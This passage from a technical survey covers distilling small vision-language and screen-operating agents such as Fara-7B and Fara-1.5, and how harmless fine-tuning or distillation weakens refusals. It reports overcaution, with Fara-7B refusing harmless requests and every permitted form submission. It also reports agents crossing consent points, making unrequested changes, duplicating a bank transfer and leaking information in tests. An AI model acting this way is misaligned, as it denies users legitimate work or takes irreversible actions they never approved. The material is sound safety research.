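Here *ℓ<sub>S</sub>* stands for the logarithms of the student's probabilities, and softmax turns the sums back into probabilities. To find *ĝ*, the researchers blur parts of the student's internal representation of the picture and record how its predictions change, which shows how those predictions can depend on the picture. They then keep only the part of the teacher's correction that a combination of these changes can reproduce.

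The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL student on Geometry3K, with the 8-billion-parameter version as its teacher. The student's average score on seven tests rose from 48.5% to 49.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 51.3% with the reduced corrections. Reducing the corrections makes the training target easier to reach but does not improve the student's vision, so the student will still misread the angle if reading it correctly requires finer vision than it has.

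The student's text can also mislead a teacher that has a clearer view of the image. In *OPD-Aha*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that received a close-up of the relevant part of the picture while the student saw only the whole. They showed the teacher increasingly long portions of answers in which the student had misread the picture. At first the teacher preferred the correct answer, but about halfway through it switched to the student's wrong one. By then the two models' predictions had converged, so ordinary on-policy distillation could provide almost no correction.

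The picture still influenced the teacher, however. Qiu and colleagues isolated this influence by running the teacher a second time with a blank image in place of the close-up:

$$q(v)\propto p^{+}(v)\left(\frac{p^{+}(v)}{p^{0}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*<sup>+</sup> with the close-up and *p*<sup>0</sup> with the blank image, and *β* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the student has described a blue car as red, and the teacher gives "red" 0.7 and "blue" 0.3 with the close-up, but 0.9 and 0.1 with the blank image. With *β* = 1, the training target becomes 0.38 for "red" and 0.62 for "blue". In the main tests, which used *β* = 4, average accuracy was higher than with an existing on-policy method, by 4.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 3.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter student. The students also learned to interrupt themselves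 with words such as "wait" and "actually", after which they relied more on the picture.

### Learning to assert unseen details

Imitation can teach a student model to state details it cannot see, just as it can teach the model to state facts it has not learned. Suppose a teacher describes three limousines parked under a monorail, but the student can only make out some vehicles. Training rewards the student for writing "three limousines" and gives it no credit for the more honest "some vehicles". The student can lower its loss by learning which details usually appear in such descriptions, and it will then state those details about new images too.

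Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues measured this effect in *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024). They trained small models on detailed picture descriptions by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then split the models' own descriptions into single statements. Three people compared each statement with the picture, and they judged 52.1% of the statements from one small model, TinyLLaVA, to be false.

The researchers then adapted the training descriptions to each student. They turned each description into questions and had the student answer each one several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, Gemini removed or generalised the detail being tested, for instance by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". TinyLLaVA's share of false statements fell to 34.0%. The share fell much less for two stronger students, from 19.3% to 15.8% for LLaVA-7B and from 19.0% to 18.4% for PaliGemma. These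 figures come from only 20 pictures and about 175 statements per model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. LLaVA-7B also became less informative, covering 47.4% of the details in the reference descriptions instead of 65.3%.

It is less clear whether the unseen details themselves cause the problem. In another test, after LLaVA-7B was trained on full descriptions, an automatic check found 47.2% of its statements false. Removing the details it could not see from the training descriptions lowered this to 33.7%, but removing random details lowered it almost as much, to 34.7%. Most of the improvement may come from making the descriptions shorter and simpler. This fits *Less is More* (2024), which argues that overly detailed training data keeps a model from ending its description in time, so it goes on to describe things that are not in the picture.

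Further training can make a model less likely to mention objects that aren't in a picture. *RLHF-V* (2023) found such objects in 63.0% of LLaVA's descriptions and 13.6% of GPT-4V's. The researchers had people correct the false passages in a third model's answers and trained that model on the corrections, which lowered its rate from 50.5% to 12.2%.

### Molmo and the need for a teacher

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the institute built them without data from closed vision-language models. It collected its own detailed captions, questions and answers about pictures, and examples of pointing to objects. The evaluation covered 11 benchmarks and 325,231 comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers. The largest Molmo, with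 72 billion parameters, matched GPT-4o and other leading closed models of the time.

Developers therefore didn't need data from a closed vision-language model to build a leading model in 2024. Molmo's largest version was still built from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B language model and OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. Its success at 72 billion parameters also doesn't show that a model with 2 billion could succeed without a teacher.

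In Xue and colleagues' experiments, a 2-billion-parameter student averaged 51.3% after reinforcement learning without a teacher, the same as with their improved distillation method. A teacher was therefore not essential on these tests, although the best result, 52.8%, came from first improving the teacher with reinforcement learning and then distilling it.

Training on descriptions written by people instead of a large model does not by itself prevent hallucination either. When Yanuka and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on human descriptions, 33.4% of its statements were false, compared with 19.3% after training on Gemini's. The human descriptions were longer and more detailed, and a small student cannot see everything that a person or a large model sees.

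Models that learn from teachers can also learn from data collected from people. Qwen3-VL's developers trained it partly on the pointing examples collected for Molmo. An agent that operates a computer needs the same skill to find the right button in a screenshot.

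## Small models that operate computer screens

A computer-use agent uses the same buttons, menus and forms as a person, so it can operate programs that offer no tools for AI agents. The student model has to learn visual and agentic skills together, because every decision starts from a screenshot. A well-documented example is Microsoft's Fara-7B, a web-browsing agent with 7 billion parameters released in November 2025. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) describe how the model learned from the runs of larger agents, and how they trained it to stop before steps that need the user's consent.

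### From screenshot to click

At each step, the model receives a screenshot and the address of the current page. It writes a short thought and one action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The browser carries out the action, and the model receives a new screenshot. The table summarises a training run in which the task was to buy GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant:

| Step | Thought | Action |
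|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product page should list the subscriptions. | Open the page |
| 2 | The prices are behind a button. | `click(831, 401)` |
| 3 | The user will need to know the price. | Memorise "$10 per month or $100 per year" |
| 4 | The purchase starts with a free trial. | `click(722, 700)` |
| 5 | Only the user can sign in. | Stop |

A model that can describe a page may still be unable to click the right button. Fara-7B writes coordinates as ordinary tokens, and the imitation loss ignores how far the student's click is from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher clicked at 831 and the student writes numbers digit by digit. Both 835 and 131 have one wrong digit, but 835 probably still lands on the button, while 131 is on the other side of the screen. Awadallah and colleagues therefore added 562,435 examples of single clicks, almost a third of the training data. Some examples named the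 button, and others gave only the purpose of the click, such as increasing the number of T-shirts by one. On ScreenSpot-V2, a test of finding items on a screen, Fara-7B scored 89.3%, compared with 86.6% for the model it was trained from. In desktop programs, it found 95.3% of text items but only 78.5% of icons.

The agent also has to keep track of its progress. A screenshot can take up thousands of tokens, so Fara-7B sees only the latest three, along with all its earlier thoughts and actions. It loses a price from an earlier page unless it wrote the price down. Finally, the agent has to recognise when to stop, because stopping too early leaves the task unfinished and continuing too long may lead it to repeat itself or commit the user to a purchase.

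### How several agents trained one model

The teacher was a system of several agents running on OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-5. About 67% of the training tasks came from an agent that explored randomly chosen websites and worked out what a person might do there. Another 28% came from pages chosen by type, such as cinema listings.

Two agents then attempted each task together. The Orchestrator planned and gave instructions, and the WebSurfer operated the browser. After every step, the Orchestrator checked whether the action had worked, whether the WebSurfer was stuck in a loop and whether it was about to do something that required consent. Three model-based verifiers then judged the finished runs. One compared the actions and answer with the task, one awarded points for each part completed, and one checked the answer against the screenshots.

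The verifiers agreed with human judges 83.3% of the time and accepted 16.7% of the runs that people considered failures. These errors do more damage on hard tasks, where the teacher fails more often. If it succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, the verifiers would accept about 16 of the successes and 13 of the failures, so about 45% of the accepted runs would be failures. With 80 successes, that share would be about 5%. Hard tasks were also scarce in the data. Without a special browser-hosting service, 3% of attempts to find flights passed, compared with 43% of the simple tasks from the main exploration set.

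The final collection had 145,603 runs across 70,117 websites and cost roughly $1 per run. The average run had 6.9 steps, although the researchers repeated some of the longer runs in training. They trained a single model on the WebSurfer's screenshots, thoughts and actions. The WebSurfer had chosen page elements from a numbered list generated from the page's code, so the researchers replaced each number with the coordinates of the element's centre. The model therefore learned to find buttons in the screenshots, which the WebSurfer had not needed to do.

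The Orchestrator's messages were not included in the training data, but they influenced what the WebSurfer wrote. For example, when the Orchestrator detected a loop, the WebSurfer's next thoughts described a new approach. Fara-7B learned to imitate these thoughts, but it runs without an Orchestrator and has to detect its own loops.

### Scores and cost

Fara-7B completed 73.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on live websites, at an average cost of $0.025 per task. An agent that used GPT-5 and the same kind of element list as the WebSurfer completed about 91% at $0.316 per task. Fara-7B was about ten times cheaper per completed task. Its cost is estimated from the market price of running its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

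The success rates come from an automatic judge. People who checked Fara-7B's runs for the company Browserbase put its accuracy at 62%. The automatic scores were much lower on harder tests, at 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web and 38.4% on WebTailBench, a new test that includes job applications and shopping on several sites. Fara-7B took an average of 41 actions per task on WebTailBench, about six times as many as in the average run it was trained on.

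### Critical points

Awadallah and colleagues define a critical point as a step that needs the user's permission, such as entering personal details to complete a purchase, sending an email or making a reservation that is hard to reverse. When the Orchestrator detected one, the software disabled all the WebSurfer's actions except stopping, so the WebSurfer stopped and wrote an explanation of why it could not continue. Fara-7B then trained on both the decision to stop and the explanation.

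This builds a form of oversight into the training data. The tendency to stop is stored in the model's weights, so it remains when someone runs the model in different software. But nothing disables the purchase button while Fara-7B runs, so the protection depends on the model recognising the critical point.

The researchers tested this with 23 tasks on copies of popular websites. Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19. In three of the other four, it took an action the user had asked for, marking emails as read in two and liking a post in one. In the fourth, it published a post without confirmation after the user had asked it to write one. Only this last case is a clear failure. With so few tasks, the true stopping rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 93%.

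The rule also proved too rigid. In *Fara-1.5*, a report on the model's successors, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Fara-7B on web forms where the user had supplied all the information and permission to submit. It completed 0% of them. It treated nearly every form as a privacy risk, even when a new system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) explained when it could go ahead. A likely reason is that its training runs never went past a critical point, so it had no examples of what to do after receiving consent.

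The Fara-1.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, have an additional action for asking the user a question. The researchers sorted tasks by whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, whether they have fully specified the task, and whether they have provided the necessary personal information. The eight combinations determine when the agent should ask. In one run, a user allowed the agent to submit a staff review but didn't answer a required question about what the employee could improve. The agent asked the user for the answer, entered it and submitted the form without asking for permission again.

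To train this behaviour, the researchers collected 8,505 runs on 133 real forms, with a model playing the user. They discarded runs that crossed a critical point without approval. A model trained on the remaining runs completed about 80% of the forms that Fara-7B had refused. According to the report, all three Fara-1.5 models still stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B, but it gives no figures for this comparison.

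The agent practised handling consent only in safe settings. On live websites, the pipeline halted a run if the agent asked about a real purchase, login or message. The researchers therefore built copies of six kinds of website, including email and calendars, where the agent could send messages and make bookings freely. Software compared the site's database before and after each run, and a judge checked that only the intended change had occurred, so a run with an unrequested deletion should have failed. However, another filter rejected inefficient runs and counted repeated checks of a page's state as waste, so it could penalise caution, as Xu and colleagues' conciseness ratings could.

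### Refusing harmful tasks

Fara-7B's training data included 3,149 refusal examples, less than 0.2% of the total. Some used harmful requests that another model had invented to fit a particular screenshot. With more refusal data, Fara-7B began to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the best sushi restaurant in New York.

| Model | Refusals on WebTailBench-Refusals | Refusals on AgentHarm-Chat |
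|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 81.9% | 94.2% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 69.3% | 84.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.4% | 3.8% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Fara-7B were trained from the same Qwen2.5-VL model, so most of the difference between them probably comes from later training. A small amount of refusal data can evidently have a large effect. But Fara-7B did not refuse about 20 of the 111 harmful tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals, even though its training data included similar tasks.

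All three Fara-1.5 models refused 100% of the same 111 tasks. However, the researchers had used those tasks as the starting point for new training examples, which differed in wording and context but covered the same categories of harm. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would respond to unfamiliar kinds of requests.

### Small agents in 2026

Fara-1.5's teacher was GPT-5.4, working as a single agent with nearly the same set of available actions as its students. The researchers stopped it from using complex web addresses to skip parts of a site, because this would be hard for small models to copy. The table compares the students with other open models on two tests of web browsing. The scores for MolmoWeb, Holo2 and GUI-Owl-1.5 come from their developers or public rankings.

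| Model | Parameters | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 7B | 66.4% | 31.3% |
| Fara-7B | 7B | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| MolmoWeb | 8B | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Holo2 | 8B | 80.2% | – |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 8B | 78.1% | 48.6% |
| Fara-1.5 | 4B | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara-1.5 | 9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara-1.5 | 27B | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (teacher) | – | 93.4% | 83.4% |

The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 had the best scores for its size when it came out. The models have been publicly available to download since July 2026, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Fara1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues. On new tasks in the six copied websites, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 71.8%, close to its teacher's 79.4%. Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, scored 18.8%.

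Other developers have used open models as teachers. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes distilling Kimi K2.5 into a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The teacher made up to four attempts at each of 10,000 tasks in various programs and produced only about 2,000 successful runs.

Small agents can now also operate phones. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of *Holo3.1* complete 72% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, up from 58% for the previous generation. Its developer, H Company, published *Holo4* (Theillard, 2026) in September. In December, Local Model Watch's *Microsoft「Sico-GUI」シリーズ公開* (2026) reported that Microsoft had released a series of agents for Android.

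The gap to the largest models is wider on desktop computers. *SCOPE-RL-9B*, an agent with 9 billion parameters, completes 54.2% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test with ordinary desktop programs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which uses a revised version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports 93.5% for Claude Opus 5 with specially designed software around it.

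The software around a model can matter more than the model's size. In *StateAct*, a new harness raised a 31-billion-parameter agent from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, it raised the same agent from 7.6 to 43.2. The leading models score only slightly higher on that benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.5 at 46.7% in September, counting partly completed tasks.

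### Wrong clicks, misread pages and irreversible steps

For Fara-1.5, a model-based judge classified the errors in each run. The table shows how often it found five of them on an updated version of WebTailBench:

| Error | 4B | 9B | 27B | GPT-5.4 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click missed its target | 35.6% | 38.1% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Answer contradicted the evidence on the page | 50.8% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 19.2% |
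| Answer had no basis at all | 21.4% | 21.9% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| Crossed a critical point without permission | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Made a lasting change nobody requested | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Awadallah and colleagues do not make clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of runs with an error. The second seems more likely, because the same judge's figure for incomplete WebVoyager runs by the 9-billion-parameter model is 65.4%, yet the model passed 86.6% of that test. The figures are therefore better for comparing kinds of error than for estimating how often an agent fails.

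The largest student missed its target about as often as the teacher but contradicted the page more than twice as often. In one run, the 9-billion-parameter model had to list jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, but included one in nearby Verona. Distillation seems to have passed on the skill of clicking better than that of reading a page accurately.

The smaller students also crossed critical points about four times as often as the largest, although all three had the same training data. A rule about consent may therefore be harder for a smaller model to learn. These rates don't show what would happen with a real user, because whenever a student asked a question during the test, the software replied with an instruction to continue without crossing a critical point.

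A missed click often has no effect, and the agent can try again. A miss is more dangerous when the buttons for archiving and deleting a file are next to each other. The agent can correctly write that it should archive the file and still delete it. Training it to stop at critical points doesn't prevent this, because the agent never decides to take the irreversible step. The mistake is also hard to find afterwards, because a screen agent's record contains only something like `click(722, 700)` where a text-based agent's would contain `delete_file`. A filter for training runs would have to examine the screenshots to recognise the deletion.

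An agent permitted to take an irreversible step once may also repeat it. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of long tasks, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. A second agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

Some submissions are harmful because of facts the agent saw on an earlier screen. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a spa session for a client. The agent sees on one page that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and on another that the hot tub is at 40 °C. UI-TARS-1.5-7B confirmed the harmful choice in 45.8% of such tasks, and OpenCUA-32B, a larger open agent, did so in 82.2%. The lower figure for UI-TARS partly reflects its limited skill, since it completed only 60.0% of the harmless versions.

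Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's instruction barely helped UI-TARS and OpenCUA, which still confirmed the harmful choice in 50.7% and 71.6% of tasks, respectively. The same warning lowered the rate for Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model used without extended reasoning, from 75.6% to 22.0%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the Fara models, but consent rules like those of Fara-1.5 might not prevent such harm, because the agent is supposed to submit a booking without asking again if the user has authorised it and supplied all the details.

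## Loss of refusals when agentic and visual skills are trained in

Most student models already refuse some harmful requests before distillation. Further training can weaken those refusals even if every example is harmless. Fara-7B's training data included refusal examples, but many collections of agent runs contain none.

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Developers usually create the training data by recording agent runs on harmless tasks and keeping the successful ones. Replies in these runs begin with a thought or an action rather than a refusal. The student can lower its loss by making such openings more likely after any request, because no example shows that harmful requests should be treated differently.

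Suppose a student refuses 90% of harmful tasks and, needlessly, 5% of harmless ones. If training raises the logit for acting by *c* relative to the logit for refusing, whatever the request, the probability of refusing changes from *p* to

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{c}}$$

With *c* = 3, needless refusals fall from 5% to 0.3%, which lowers the training loss. Refusals of harmful tasks fall from 90% to 31%, but this doesn't affect the loss because the data include no harmful tasks.

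Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that training Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web tasks changed how it began its responses. Before training, all its refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals of harmful coding tasks began with "I can't". Afterwards, the model gave high probabilities to words that begin an action instead.

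A model that has stopped refusing can still register that a request is harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on ordinary data and produced 138 new versions. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They fitted the probes to the original models, applied them unchanged to the new versions, and measured the separation between the two kinds of request:

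$$d'=\frac{m_{\text{harmful}}-m_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

Here *m* is the average probe score for each kind of request and *s* is the spread of the scores. At the last token of the request, every version kept at least 97% of the original separation. The chat template then adds a few markers that mark the start of the model's turn, and at the last of these the model computes the first token of its answer. At that marker, the 84 versions that had become at least 10 percentage points more compliant with harmful requests kept a median of 38% of the separation, while the other versions kept 87%.

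A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Still, the result suggests that a repair should get the model to refuse the requests it already detects as harmful, rather than teach it again which requests are harmful.

The type of data made a large difference. Cao and colleagues trained seven of the models three times on each dataset. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and training on Dolly, a similar set, did so in 18. A language model wrote Alpaca's answers and people wrote Dolly's, so it seems to matter little whether the examples come from a teacher. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly left refusals intact. Repeating a run with another seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a developer who tests one student can't assume the next will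 behave the same way.

### Agents trained on web and coding tasks

Hahm and colleagues trained three open models on demonstrations of harmless web tasks, and trained the same three and two closed models on harmless coding tasks. The paper doesn't say whether a teacher model or people produced the demonstrations, so its results are evidence about training on agent runs in general rather than about distillation specifically.

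The web agents faced 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods and posting offensive messages, from WebDojo, a benchmark built by the same researchers. The coding agents faced 2,085 harmful tasks from RedCode-Exec, such as deleting system files. The attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks an agent carries out, and the refusal rate is the share it declines. The table shows results before and after training.

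| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Coding | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
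| Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Attack success rose in every case, but partly because the agents had become more competent. An agent that can't use a website can't carry out a harmful task on it, even if it doesn't refuse. Before training, Llama carried out 15 of the 63 harmful web tasks, refused 20 and failed at the other 28. Afterwards it carried out 39 and refused 5. At least four of those 39 must be tasks it had previously tried and failed, because it had completed or refused only 35 before training.

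Qwen is a clearer case. After training, its refusals of web tasks rose from 2 to 8, but the number it carried out also rose, from 9 to 36. Lost refusals can't explain that increase, because Qwen refused almost none of the tasks before training. It may have refused so few partly because Hahm and colleagues gave the web agents standing instructions, both before and after training, to try their best not to reject what the user asked for.

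All five models refused fewer coding tasks after training. GLM's refusal rate fell by 12 points while its attack success rate rose by 9, so lost refusals could account for the whole increase. For Qwen, lost refusals could account for at most 6 points of the 28-point increase. Llama's change in coding skill is uncertain because the paper reports the same score before and after training but elsewhere gives 84.3% for the trained agent.

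WebDojo also includes harmless tasks with instructions similar to the harmful ones. Reporting each agent's success on these tasks before and after training would show more directly how much of the increase came from competence. An agent that has become able to do harm needs stronger refusals than it had before, even if training removed none of its existing ones.

### Refusals in text and in action

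A student model that passes a chat-based safety test may still be unsafe as an agent, because a model can refuse a harmful request in text but act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in text led to unsafe tool calls when tools were available.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with images. The researchers sent harmful requests about pictures to 11 vision-language models, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The smallest open model, AdaReasoner-7B, which its developers had tuned for tool use, failed to refuse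 66.3% of requests without tools and 71.2% with them. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% without tools and 18.1% with them.

The tools' output seemed to have little effect on failures, which were about as common when the zoom tool secretly returned the original picture. But the more tools a model called, the more often it failed, perhaps because the original request was further back in the text. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. A developer can make this change in the harness without retraining the student.

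Without tools, 55.6% of successful refusals began by declining directly, while with tools, 52.3% began by describing the picture. An agent's habit of first reporting what it has observed may compete with the habit of refusing at the start of an answer.

Training on tool use can also change behaviour that refusal tests don't cover. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless tool-use runs. In a test that gives the model a motive to leak information, its leaking rate rose from 4.6% to 15.5%.

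### A prefix that restores some refusals

Since refusals depend heavily on the first words of a reply, Hahm and colleagues placed "I can't" at the start of every reply by the Llama web agent, which then refused all the harmful tasks. But its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. On coding tasks, the same words raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1% and lowered success on harmless tasks from 84.3% to 46.8%.

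The researchers then searched for a better prefix with a method called PING. GPT-4o wrote five candidates in each of 20 rounds. They scored each candidate by adding the share of harmless tasks the agent completed to the share of harmful tasks it refused. In later rounds, GPT-4o could use the best candidates so far as examples.

The chosen prefixes raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks. Success on harmless tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points in both areas, and by no more than 5 for any agent. The gains were uneven, however. Llama's coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks with its prefix, and 39.1% when the researchers added WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests.

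The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when Hahm and colleagues added an optimised prefix to its reply, but only 14.3% when they added optimised text to the user's message instead. Developers of closed models often don't let customers write the start of a reply, so the researchers had to use the user's message for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The added text worked better on these models than on Llama, raising Gemini's refusals by 66 percentage points.

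Adding a prefix takes little compute because it leaves the student's weights unchanged, but this also means it protects only agents whose operators use it. Anyone who downloads the student and runs it without the prefix gets a model without the restored refusals.

### Distilling refusals can also weaken them

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether having students learn refusals from a safer teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, would avoid the problem. They collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and trained several students on those answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages that weren't in the training data.

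The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. Gemma-2-2B did so for 5.0% before training and 19.7% afterwards, averaged over several seeds. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.6%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9% in one run, but this could be due to chance. Larger students also got worse, with Gemma-3-12B's rate rising by 6.8 percentage points, so Gemma-2-2B's small size does not fully explain its increase.

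Zhang and colleagues suspect that these results come from the 33% of the teacher's answers that they call boundary answers, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive topic carefully without giving harmful help. A student may learn to engage with such topics without learning where its teacher would stop. A lack of refusals in the data can't explain the results, since more than half the teacher's answers were plain refusals.

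Training new students only on plain refusals brought Llama's unsafe rate down to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both below their original rates. Gemma-2-2B's was 12.0%, lower than after training on all the answers but still more than double its original rate. The students also became worse at mathematics. Gemma's score on a set of word problems fell from 60.6% to 53.0% after training on all the answers and to 55.3% after training on plain refusals. Some of the damage therefore probably came from overwriting earlier training in general, not only from the boundary answers.

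Distilling reasoning has had mixed effects on how well models resist attacks. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. After distillation, the success rate of one type of attack on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, while other distilled models resisted the attack about as well as before or better.

### The prompt template changes the damage

Chat templates influence how much of a student's safety survives distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small students on the harmless Dolly data, using larger models from the same families as teachers. Their loss gave equal weight to the answers in the dataset and to the teacher's probabilities:

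$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The researchers trained students on text with the usual chat markers or on text with the markers removed. They tested all the students with the markers, as developers normally would. The table gives attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests. The last column shows the rates for students trained on the same data without a teacher.

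| Student | Test | Before training | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers | Trained with markers, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
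| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation with the markers did more damage in every comparison. The teacher's probabilities were often not the cause, because Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both tests did slightly worse when trained on the data alone. On HarmBench, however, distillation harmed Llama and Gemma more than training on the data alone did.

The researchers also compared each model's refusal direction, the direction in its internal states along which harmful and harmless requests differ most on average. Distillation without markers left Gemma's direction nearly unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical). After distillation with markers, the similarity was 0.53 and the gap between harmful and harmless requests had halved.

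Leaving out the markers has two drawbacks. First, the students learn less from the harmless data. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to only 23.6, compared with 30.2 with the markers. Second, the protection depends partly on using the student in a different format from the one it trained in, because the training weakened refusals mostly in the format it used. When Budathoki and colleagues tested Gemma without the markers, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before training to 41.0% after distillation without markers.

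Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the combination of teacher and student templates matters more than the student's template alone, which they consider the main cause. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's attack success rate reached 51.4% when both teacher and student used the markers, compared with 18.3% when only the student used them and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Using different formats may simply make it harder for the student to learn from the teacher's probabilities.

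The method would probably be difficult to apply to agents. A student has to learn the exact tool-call format its harness uses, so its training can't differ much from its later use. The experiments covered only ordinary instructions, not agent runs.

### Safety loss in vision-language models

Adding vision to a language model can weaken the refusals it learned from text. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes earlier findings that visual instruction tuning, used to train LLaVA, erodes a language model's safety and that additional safety training can restore it. One proposed reason for the loss is that the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model turns images into internal states that the model's existing safety mechanism doesn't respond to.

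Safety training that a developer adds later can be just as fragile. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which complied with 48.0% of the harmful requests in a vision-language test. Safety training reduced this to 0%. They then trained the model on ScienceQA, a set of harmless science questions, and its compliance rose to 33.3%. Training the original model on ScienceQA barely changed its compliance, which was 46.8% afterwards.

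A vision-language model can also recognise a dangerous object without concluding that a request is dangerous. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether a user's proposed action was safe, using 60 pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as whether a traffic light was red. The models judged the action safe in 78 cases where it was unsafe, but in 61 of these they correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous detail. Better visual recognition alone would therefore not fix most of these mistakes. The same general pattern appeared in Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from its larger Muse. The researchers recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards by making the text after the picture draw more strongly on the relevant parts of the picture.

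Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied a different cause of misbehaviour, harmful training data. They trained Gemma3-4B on faces paired with racist answers, which two larger models had written on request. They asked it unrelated questions and had another model score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7 for questions with pictures and reached 41.2 for text-only questions. These averages use the worst of three answers to each question, so they overstate how harmful a typical answer is.

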